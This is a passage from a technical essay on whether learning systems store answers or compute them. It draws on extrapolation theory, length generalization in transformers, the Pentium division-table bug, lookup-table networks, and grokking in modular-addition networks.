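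The system fails the test of extrapolation even though it follows a rule, the second formula. It answers 126 for 6, 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. A tester who expected 6 and saw only the first answer might conclude that the system had only memorized its examples, but could tell from the other two answers that it had not.

Adding more examples doesn't determine how to extrapolate. If the training data also include the point (6, 6), a formula with a sixth bracket, (x − 6), fits all six points and departs from y = x at 7. Multiplying the product of the brackets by a suitable constant can produce any value at the next point. For example, with 11/120 in front of the product, the formula with five brackets gives 17 at 6.

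A learner can therefore go beyond its data only if it has an inductive bias, a tendency to choose some functions over others that fit equally well. A learner that prefers short formulas, for example, will choose y = x. Kripke's quus raises a similar difficulty about what people mean by "plus". Mathematical guarantees of extrapolation include the bias in their assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026), for instance, proves that stable extrapolation is possible for functions of very many variables, but only within restricted classes.

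### What counts as outside the data

The number 6 lies outside the range from 1 to 5. For inputs with many dimensions, a common definition of the range is the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest point to the largest. On a flat surface, it is the area inside an elastic band stretched around the points.

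Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that almost all learning from images is extrapolation by this definition. An image with d pixels is a point in d dimensions. They cite a theorem that, when points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion training points.

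Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent each image. With 10 of the numbers, at least 90 percent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits, 1 percent for ImageNet photographs and zero for a collection of small photographs. Since networks classify such images well, they conclude that an image's position inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will classify it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, so learners must make predictions outside the hull even when test data come from the same source as the training data.

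If correctly handling inputs outside the hull were enough, the criterion would exclude almost nothing. A program that stores every training image and copies the label of the closest one also gets most handwritten digits right, although it has no rule for what makes a seven. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies to Balestriero and colleagues that most test images lie inside the hull in another representation of the data. He also finds that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull does.

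Whether a pair of numbers lies outside the hull of the training data can depend on how the numbers are labelled. In the earlier example of addition modulo 113, the training pairs use only the numbers 0 to 56, so the pair 100 and 90 lies outside their hull. Doubling every number modulo 113 relabels 0 to 56 as the even numbers from 0 to 112, and the rest as the odd numbers in between. The pair 100 and 90 becomes 87 and 67, which lies inside the hull of the relabelled training pairs. The rule is still addition modulo 113, since 87 + 67 gives 41, the new label of the right answer, 77.

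The pair is outside the training support either way, so training support is the better boundary for this criterion. But how hard it is to generalize beyond that boundary still depends on how the learner represents the numbers.

### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies when a learner's guesses about a language must eventually be right. A language here is any set of strings of symbols. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two ways of presenting a language to the learner. A text lists every string in the language, in any order. An informant lists every possible string and labels each as in the language or not. The learner guesses the language after each example and succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and correct.

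Suppose a language is either every string of a's (a rule) or only those up to some maximum length (a finite list). If a learner that sees only strings from the language guesses the rule when the list is right, no further example will contradict it. If it always guesses the shortest list that fits, it will never arrive at the rule. Gold proved that no learner can avoid both mistakes when the possibilities include every finite language and at least one infinite language.

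Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used this theorem to argue that children, who seem to get no examples marked as wrong, must have an innate ability specific to language. The theorem shows that a learner with only a text needs some restriction on its guesses, but it doesn't show where that restriction comes from.

An informant makes the task much easier. The learner can go through a list of hypotheses, simplest first, and guess the first one that fits every example so far. Each wrong hypothesis ahead of the right one fails on some example, so the learner eventually reaches the right one. For the five points, it would guess y = x until it saw that 6 goes with 126. But it can never tell from the examples alone that it has reached the right hypothesis.

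In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how long the training strings must be for such a learner. They assume that the learner sees every string up to that length, with the right answer, and has unlimited computing power. For a finite-state machine with c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough, because if two machines of that size ever give different answers, they do so on some string within that length.

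The odd-or-even program has two states, so a learner that prefers machines with few states will get the rule from the seven strings of up to two digits, counting the empty string. It will then be right for strings of any length. The learner can be sure of this only if it already knows that two states are enough. Otherwise, the true machine might change its behaviour after the thousandth digit.

For some kinds of rules, no program can work out a sufficient length. Chen and colleagues prove this for any kind of rule where no program can always tell whether two descriptions define the same language. Context-free grammars, which describe nested patterns such as matched brackets, are an example.

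### Transformers trained on short inputs

Researchers call it length generalization when a network trained on short inputs is right on longer ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that it must happen for certain tasks. Their learner is an idealization:

1. For each length n, it considers transformers that can take inputs of up to n symbols.
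2. It keeps those that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols.
3. From these it chooses one that is nearly as simple as possible, judged by the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights, among other things.

The theorem concerns tasks that a single "limit transformer" can do at every input length. A limit transformer is a mathematical object that accepts inputs of any length but can use a symbol's position only through a repeating pattern or within a fixed distance. For such a task, once n is large enough, every transformer the learner chooses gives the right answer on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof resembles Gold's. The preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually fails on some training input.

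The theorem covers every task that has a program in a suitable version of C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. One such task is deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. The theorem does not cover adding two numbers of any length or copying an arbitrary string. Copying requires an amount of information proportional to the input's length to pass from the first half of the input to the second, but in a limit transformer this amount grows only with the logarithm of the length.

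The odd-or-even task has no C-RASP program either, although a machine with two states can do it. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The networks extrapolated on the 13 of 17 simple languages that had a program, but not on the other four. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, do well on all 17. Whether a rule counts as simple therefore depends on the machine that has to learn it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that the standard complexity classes do not predict where transformers extrapolate, and that C-RASP is a much better predictor. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes similar guarantees for tasks whose vocabulary grows with the inputs.

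Huang and colleagues' theorem gives no figure for how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) provides one for limit transformers with one or two layers. It shows that every long input has a short counterpart with nearly the same effect on the network. For example, if only the proportions of letters matter, 600 a's and 400 b's have the same effect as three a's and two b's. A network that is right on the short inputs must then be approximately right on the long ones.

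*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length for C-RASP. A C-RASP program of depth two can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve a given equation in whole numbers. It agrees with a program that rejects every string on all strings too short to contain a solution, and on all strings if the equation has no solution. A method for calculating a sufficient training length could therefore be used to find out whether any such equation has a solution, which mathematicians have proved no general method can do. The result also applies to transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers everywhere except within attention, the step that combines information from different positions.

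If a transformer also rounds within attention, a sufficient length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. A program that accepts only strings with at least a million a's needs only 20 bits to store the threshold. On every shorter string, it gives the same output as a program that rejects everything. Yang and colleagues offer this as one reason trained transformers extrapolate only to a limited length, for example from 50 symbols to 150, before their accuracy falls.

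In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. Checking for more than k a's takes a program whose size grows with the logarithm of k, so the number of strings needed grows at most as a power of k. Checking for an even number of a's, up to 2k, takes a list of cases (zero, two, four and so on), so the program's size grows in proportion to k and the bound is exponential in k. An upper bound doesn't show that this many strings are needed, but trained networks do fail on this task at moderate values of k. The rule for evenness, which a finite automaton can implement with two states, is thus close to a lookup table in C-RASP.

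Longer examples can help far more than additional ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study transformers that round every number and have no information about positions. They prove that if two such transformers give the same output on every input up to a certain length C, they give the same output on all inputs. This is because a simple machine can track whether their outputs have differed, and it never returns to a state it has left. If it can reach a state where they differ, it can do so within C steps.

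Few random training strings of length C go through all those steps. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 20, doubling the string length reduces the number of training strings the theory requires by a factor of more than 500,000. In experiments with ordinary training, longer strings also substantially reduced the number needed. Henry and colleagues concede that the constants in their formulas are too large to give realistic figures for actual networks.

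### How much success and failure prove

These theorems show when a learner that prefers simple programs will extrapolate, but a trained network might extrapolate without containing any such program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs inside small transformers. They rewrote each network as a very long program, removed the parts that made little difference to its answers, and replaced others with simple standard operations. They counted the simplified program as a success if it matched the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. For a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, they reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

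Where networks extrapolated, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages. It failed for every network that did not extrapolate. This is good evidence that extrapolation and short shared procedures occur together in small networks. The failures are harder to interpret because the extracted program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, while training inputs had at most 50. A network that followed a rule only up to 50 symbols would also have failed this test.

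Extrapolation is strong evidence against a table when the test has many possible answers. A table that had to guess would get ten sums modulo 113 right about once in 3 × 10²⁰ attempts. Success shows that steps the network learned from the training inputs also work on the new ones. It doesn't show that one rule covers the whole domain, since a heuristic ensemble (a collection of partial rules) could also extrapolate to some extent.

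A system can fail beyond its training data without being a lookup table. It may have learned an unintended rule, like the formula that gives 126, or its design may prevent it from applying the intended rule at every length, as with addition in limit transformers. It may also follow the right procedure but run out of precision. The wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. If they fit another short formula, the system probably learned the wrong rule. Errors that become more common with length suggest a limit on how well it can apply the right one.

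## Tables inside algorithms in machines of known design

Engineered machines follow a known procedure, unlike trained networks, and many contain lookup tables. They are useful for examining the criterion of shared internal structure because we can change one stored entry and work out which answers change.

### Small tables used many times

To multiply two ten-digit numbers by long multiplication, a pupil recalls 100 products of single digits, shifts them into place and adds them up. Like Levesque's store of sums, the memorized products are a lookup table if the task is only to multiply single digits. Replacing 56 with 54 as the product of 7 × 8 makes one answer in 100 wrong. With ten-digit numbers, the same change spoils every product in which the top number contains a 7 and the bottom number contains an 8, which is about 42 percent of them. (The errors can't cancel out, because each one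 makes the result too small.)

A scientific computer that IBM announced in 1959, the 1620, did arithmetic like this. It had no conventional circuits for adding and looked up sums of digits in a table in its memory. By changing the contents of that table, programmers could make the machine add unsigned numbers in any base from 5 to 9. (Some language models also have parts that resemble entries in a table of digit sums, as a later section describes.)

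The Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a general computer, reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape, and its whole program is a table. This one adds 1 to a binary number, starting from the right-hand digit:

| Symbol read | Symbol written | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one place left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

These three entries work for binary numbers of any length. If the entry for a blank is wrong, the machine fails only on numbers whose binary form is all ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 15. There are infinitely many of these, but only 29 among the first billion whole numbers, so a tester who picks numbers at random would probably miss the fault.

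Engineers also build whole chips from small tables. A field-programmable gate array contains thousands of them, which its owner fills in and connects. One column of a binary adder needs two eight-bit tables, one for the digit and one for the carry, so a 32-column adder takes 512 bits. A single table of all the sums of two 32-bit numbers would take about 6 × 10²⁰ bits. Although each column has its own copy of the two tables, a typical entry is used in about one sum in eight.

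### How the Pentium divided

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, became famous for a fault in a table of this kind. The hard part of long division is choosing the next digit of the quotient. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which makes the choice easier by allowing negative digits. If one digit is slightly too high, a negative digit after it can correct the error. The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

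The chip first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2. It starts with the number to be divided as the remainder, p, and repeats three steps with the divisor, d:

1. Look up a digit q in a table, using the leading digits of p and d.
2. Subtract q × d from p.
3. Multiply the result by 4 to get the new p.

The quotient is the first digit, plus a quarter of the second, plus a sixteenth of the third, and so on. To divide 1.75 by 1.25, for example, the chip can start with the digit 1. This leaves 0.5, which becomes 2 after step 3. The next digit can be 2, which leaves −0.5, or −2 after step 3, so the digit after that can be −2. Continuing this way gives 1 + 2/4 − 2/16 + 2/64 − …, which approaches the right answer, 1.4. If the second digit is 1 instead, the digits can run 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, and the sum also approaches 1.4.

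The method can choose between two valid digits, but it can't recover from an invalid one. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains that p must never exceed 8/3 of d in size, because the remaining digits can't make up a larger amount even if they are all 2.

The table has 2,048 cells, in 16 columns for different ranges of the divisor. In double precision, a standard format with 53 binary digits, there are about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of numbers to divide, ignoring scale. The chip handles every pair by running the same loop 34 times and consulting the same table.

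### The missing entries

In 1994 Intel said that an error in a script had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) reports 16 missing entries, one at the top of each column, based on reading the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope. Each entry should have been 2 but was 0. Five of them cause the bug, and the other 11 have no effect because no division reaches them.

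*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Edelman and Pratt, 2005) had described only the five harmful entries. It relied on a model that the engineer Tim Coe had worked out from the chip's wrong answers, which couldn't reveal faults in cells that no division reaches. Ventium's *The r4 SRT divider and the FDIV bug*, which documents a reconstruction of the Pentium's divider, also gives the number as 16, but it cites Shirriff, so it is not an independent count. It does confirm that the faulty table is enough to produce the known wrong answers.

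Shirriff also rejects Intel's explanation. To save time, the chip postpones carrying and stores the remainder as two numbers. When it looks up a digit, it adds only their leading digits, so it may use the cell below the correct one. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits, but not the top one. The missing cells are the ones that would have been lost if they had also lowered the top boundary, which suggests a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error, as Pratt had suspected.

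### Why the errors were rare

When a division reaches one of the five cells, the chip uses 0 instead of 2, and the remainder grows to more than ten times the divisor. The digits already found are correct, but the chip can't find the rest. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. It divided 7,654,321 by the same number correctly.

Five of the 2,048 cells are bad, but Pratt puts the error rate at only one in 9 billion random divisions in double precision. In single precision, which has fewer digits, only 1,738 pairs of numbers give a wrong answer.

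Divisions reach some cells more often than others. Edelman proves that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and never before the ninth step. The fifth to tenth binary digits after the point in the divisor must also all be ones. Only 5 divisors in 1,024 meet the conditions, and only about one in 44 million divisions by those divisors goes wrong. Shirriff adds that where two quotient digits are valid, the table tends to give the higher one, which keeps the remainder away from the bad cells. In a simulation without the postponed carries, no division reached those cells.

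The five missing entries in the Pentium's division table caused errors for about 2.3 × 10²¹ pairs of double-precision numbers, because many different divisions share the step that uses each entry. In a table of finished quotients, a missing entry would affect only one quotient. The affected pairs are spread unevenly over a huge domain. Coe found that the divisors most at risk were those just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27. Pratt found that when small whole numbers were each reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

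A billion random divisions would have had an 89 percent chance of not triggering the bug. Pratt points out that testing every reachable cell might not have helped either, because testers don't design tests for cells they believe are unreachable. Correct answers also reveal little about the table's contents, because where two digits are valid, both lead to the right quotient. Edelman notes that only the bug made it possible to tell which digits some of the cells contained.

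### Networks made only of lookup tables

In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) asked whether a system that only memorizes can generalize. The task was to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Each image had 784 black or white pixels, so a complete table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows (about 10²³⁶), but there were only 60,000 training images.

Chatterjee instead built five layers of 1,024 small tables, followed by a single table that gave the answer. Each table in the first layer received a few randomly chosen pixels, and each later table received the outputs of a few randomly chosen tables in the layer before. For each pattern of inputs, a table stored the final answer that had most often occurred with it in training. Training consisted only of counting, without gradually adjusting weights.

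With eight inputs per table, the network was right on 87 percent of 10,000 new images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger tables memorized more but eventually generalized less:

| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training images per row, on average | Right on training images | Right on new images | Right on training images with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15,000 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
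| 8 | 256 | 234 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

The averages of images per row come from simple division, and the actual counts vary widely because some patterns are much more common than others. Still, the averages suggest why the larger tables did worse on new images. A row shared by hundreds of images records the label that usually goes with its pattern, while a row with only one image records just that image's label. When rows have so few images, new images also often lead to rows that training never filled.

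So each component was a lookup table, but the network was not a lookup table for images. It was also not a good classifier by the standards of the time. Copying the label of the most similar training image gave the right answer 97 percent of the time, and a conventional neural network reached 98 percent. Chatterjee's result shows that a system can generalize even if every part of it was filled in by memorization, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks work by memorizing.

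### Steps that depend on their content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, proposes a distinction that might separate tables from algorithms more directly. A content-specific step gives suitable results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. Someone may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", but this habit doesn't help them draw conclusions about parrots. A step that is not content-specific treats every input the same way. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" imply that Abe flies, and the same inference works for robins or meerkats.

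Shea argues that the steps from layer to layer in a basic neural network are typically content-specific. In an image classifier, for example, different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes. Some newer systems also store memories of past situations and use the same calculation to measure how similar each one is to the present, whatever the memory contains. Content-specific steps are fast, but a system that relies on them to respond to long sequences of past events needs a prepared response for each sequence, as Block's table does.

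In long multiplication, recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 is content-specific, while shifting each product into its column is not. But this distinction is different from the one between tables and algorithms, since the content-specific entry for 7 × 8 is used in 42 percent of multiplications of two ten-digit numbers. Shea likewise notes that a network as a whole is not a lookup table, because later layers can use the result of an early step many times.

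As a rough test, Shea also asks whether the right response to one input carries any information about the right response to others. This test can mislead if we apply it to the task instead of the mechanism. For example, the right answers in addition modulo 113 are closely related, but a full table stores each one separately and doesn't use the relation.

The distinction still helps predict what will carry over to new material. When programmers adapted the 1620 to another base, they had to replace the digit sums in its table, but the procedure for working through the columns stayed the same.

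### Does the answer depend on the level?

One could conclude from these machines that "table" and "algorithm" are just two descriptions of the same thing. The Pentium's divider computes quotients with an algorithm that looks up each digit in a table. Shirriff found that the chip stores even this table as 112 rows of transistors, each of which recognizes a pattern. One row supplies the digit for 4 cells and another for 64, and no transistors serve only the missing entries. Harwood's test is to look for a row for each input, so it would not detect a table here. When Intel corrected the chip, it filled all the unused cells with 2, which removed the jagged boundary and reduced the number of rows to 74.

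For a similar reason, Shea restricts the claim about neural networks to patterns of activity across whole layers. At a lower level, the network multiplies and adds in the same way for every input, and those operations are not content-specific.

But once we have named the task and the stored part, the number of inputs that depend on that part is a fact about the machine:

| Task | Stored part | Inputs whose answers depend on it |
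|---|---|---|
| Multiply two single digits | Entry for 7 × 8 | 1 of 100 |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | Entry for 7 × 8 | About 42 percent |
| Choose a quotient digit on the Pentium | One cell | 1 of 2,048 |
| Divide two double-precision numbers on the Pentium | One of the five bad cells | About 4.5 × 10²⁰ pairs on average |
| Reply to a judge from Block's table | One stored reply | 1 conversation so far |

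The answer depends on the description, but it isn't arbitrary. We have to count the answers that would change if a part were altered, which can differ from how often the machine uses that part. For example, many divisions use table cells where two digits are valid, and replacing one valid digit with the other changes no quotient. A part can also affect only a small fraction of answers and still be shared by many. The faulty cells affect a tiny fraction of divisions, but each one affects an enormous number of them.

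## Networks trained from scratch on small tasks

Unlike the Pentium, a trained network has no design that researchers can consult. But if the task is small, they can train a network from random weights, test it on every possible input and examine its parts at each stage of training. In some of these experiments, the network first stores its answers and later computes them.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks had no information about its digits or size. One network, trained on half of the division table, got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out examples barely improved for about 100,000 steps and came close to 100 percent only after nearly a million. They called this late generalization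 grokking. A researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, when the networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together. On some tables, the networks only memorized the training examples. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they did not generalize in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. That formula is only a few characters longer than the one for addition, so a short description doesn't guarantee that a network will find the rule.

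Delayed generalization doesn't prove that a network has learned an algorithm either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in much simpler statistical models, including linear regression (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced it in image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks (*Omnigrok*, 2022). Researchers have to examine a network's parts to find out what has changed inside it.

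### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113. They found that their network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. An ordinary clock is enough to show the method. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To add them:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each angle. For 10 they are 0.5 and −0.866, and for 3 they are 0 and 1.
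2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is cos a cos b − sin a sin b, or 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b, or −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These values belong to the angle 30°, which is one o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total, which equals 0.866 cos c + 0.5 sin c. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

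On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer itself. The network avoids this by using several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. At frequency 14, moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a full turn instead of 1/113. The main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each of its neighbours about −2.

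Step 1 uses a lookup table with a separate list of weights for each of the 113 numbers. But each list contributes to 225 of the 12,769 sums, and the later steps handle every sum. So the network has a small table inside a general algorithm, much like a pupil who does long multiplication using memorized products of single digits.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. Accuracy did not change when they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency.

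### How the rule replaced the stored answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they went back through training, deleted those frequencies at each stage, and measured the loss on the training pairs. The deletion should raise the loss only a little if the network has stored its answers, but a lot if it works them out by rotation.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network learned the training pairs without using those frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, deleting them did more and more damage, so the network was already building the rotation method, even though its loss on unseen pairs stayed high. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps, as the stored answers disappeared. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorized answers had until then acted as noise that obscured the general method.

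Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Rotation gets the same answers as memorization with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar restraint. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues didn't use it. The network also had room for the complete table, by the capacity estimates given earlier, so lack of space was not the cause. Still, Beckmann and Queloz report that measures of a network's internal complexity, including description length, typically fall when it groks.

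### Different methods for the same sums

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesizes that only two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing family includes more than one method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, used rotation, which they call the clock method. In the second, they fixed the attention step, so the network couldn't use it to multiply values from the two inputs, and it learned what they call the pizza method.

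This method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Measured from the centre of an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°, as does the midpoint between 0 and 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have midpoints on this one line, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to determine which line is closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices.

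The method fails for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. The pizza network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent. The clock network got every sum right with three. The pizza network therefore has something in common with a heuristic ensemble, because it combines the results from several circles, although each circle applies a general procedure that fails for opposite numbers.

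*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various circuits networks learn. So whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

An unsuitable analysis can also make a rule look like disorder. When researchers examined networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, they found that the networks used all frequencies instead of a few, and suspected a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had been looking for the frequencies of addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 4 (which is 2²) by 3 (which is 2³), we can add the exponents on a clock with four hours. The sum is 5, which is 1 on this clock, so the answer is 2¹, or 2. If we arrange the numbers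 by exponent, a few frequencies again account for what the network does. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that a network given only symbols can't distinguish multiplication modulo p (without zero) from addition modulo p − 1.

### A table that passes a test for algorithms

Analysis can also find a rule in a system that has none. Janati and colleagues showed this with their table of 3,830 stored sums, which got 0.88 percent of the unseen pairs right on their first random split. They then filtered the table's scores to keep only the patterns that depend on a + b, using the kind of filter researchers use to isolate the rotation method. After filtering, the table got 100 percent of the unseen pairs right on all five splits.

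The filter is mathematically the same as replacing the scores for each pair with the average over all 113 pairs that have the same sum modulo 113. Suppose 60 + 70 is not in the table. The filter averages its scores with those for 0 + 17, 1 + 16 and 110 other pairs. About 34 of the 113 pairs are in the table, and each gives a score of 1 to the answer 17 and zero to every other answer. The remaining pairs give zero to every answer. The average is therefore about 0.3 for 17 and zero for everything else. The filter adds the information that these pairs belong together, which is not in the table, and grouping pairs by their sum is the whole task.

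High accuracy after such a filter is therefore not evidence that a network can add. At step 3,000, one of Janati and colleagues' networks got 95.14 percent of all pairs right with the filter, but only 0.30 percent of unseen pairs right without it. The table produces the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that the network already contained a hidden algorithm. Finding that a few frequencies are enough doesn't show this either, because with a small adjustment to its scores, the table gets every pair right when the filter keeps any single frequency.

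Some other tests distinguish the table from a trained network. When Janati and colleagues removed the patterns that depend on the sum, the table still got its own 3,830 pairs right, whereas trained networks' accuracy fell to about 1.5 percent or less over the whole grid. The deletion test that Nanda and colleagues applied to training pairs works in a similar way. Much of their evidence also comes from the weights, which involves no averaging over pairs with equal sums.

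Janati and colleagues also trained a new output layer to read the network's internal state, using only the training pairs. The new layer got at most 1.12 percent of the unseen pairs right with networks that had only memorized their examples, and at least 99.4 percent with networks that had grokked. This is a fairer test because the new layer gets no information about which unseen pairs have equal sums. Anyone who claims to detect an algorithm should first try the test on a table known to contain none.

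The new output layer also helped to separate competence from performance. Some networks suddenly lost their accuracy long after grokking. In one case, a single update to the original output layer cut accuracy on unseen pairs from nearly 100 percent to 0.93 percent. But with new output layers, all five failed networks of this design got at least 98.2 percent right, so they had kept most of what they needed for addition. In a slightly different design, the damage came from updates to the number lists used in step 1, and new output layers recovered between 3 and 94 percent.

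### Leaving out a whole block

In all these experiments, the unseen pairs were scattered at random among the training pairs. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, instead removed a square of neighbouring sums from the training data. They call a model's reasoning rule-based if the model does equally well however they split the data, and case-based if the model fails when similar examples are missing from training.

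Most of their tests used GPT-2, an older language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70 percent of the sums, it got all the others right. When they left out only the 441 sums in a square around 50 + 50, it was right near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. With a square about half as wide, it made no mistakes.

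Training the model to write out the sum digit by digit changed the pattern of errors. It got 42 + 43 right but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained. Hu and colleagues count this as case-based reasoning too, because the model could only repeat steps from its training examples. But the failures come from one missing step that many sums share, like the missing entries in the Pentium's table, so the model was closer to an algorithm with a gap in its digit table than to a table of complete sums.

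Hu and colleagues also trained five networks from scratch on addition modulo 59, using the same design and settings as Zhong and colleagues. Networks of this kind get every pair right when a random 20 percent is missing from training. But when they removed a central square with only 8 percent of the pairs from the training data, all five networks made errors inside it. Grokking on a random split therefore does not guarantee that a network will give the right answers outside its training support.

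Hu and colleagues conclude that the networks depend on having seen similar cases. The network receives 29 and 30 as unrelated symbols, so "similar" can't simply mean numerically close here. Multiplying every number by 8 modulo 59, like the doubling modulo 113 described earlier, would put the numbers that define the square eight apart but leave the network's task exactly as hard. In both versions, the split removes every sum in which both numbers come from a certain group. A procedure that goes wrong only on those sums fits the training data perfectly, much as quus does in Kripke's example. The errors show that the networks did not learn addition over the whole grid, but they don't show that the networks stored each sum separately.

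Larger pretrained models gave less clear results. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, got 97.5 percent of sums right inside a large square of base-9 additions left out of its training data, compared with almost 100 percent when the test sums were chosen at random. Hu and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of case-based reasoning, but a model that gets so much of the square right must be using steps that carry over to it. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, showed no obvious drop in accuracy inside the square in base 9 until Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so any general method it had depended on the familiar symbols.

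### Checking the mechanism instead of the score

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to turn this kind of internal analysis into a pass-or-fail test. The task was to translate English requests into database commands. A request might mention a "url" when the database calls that column "website", so a model needs the schema, the database's list of column names, to be sure which name to use. They trained two copies of a small model pretrained on short stories, one with the schema and one without it. The copy without the schema could only learn which names usually go with which requests.

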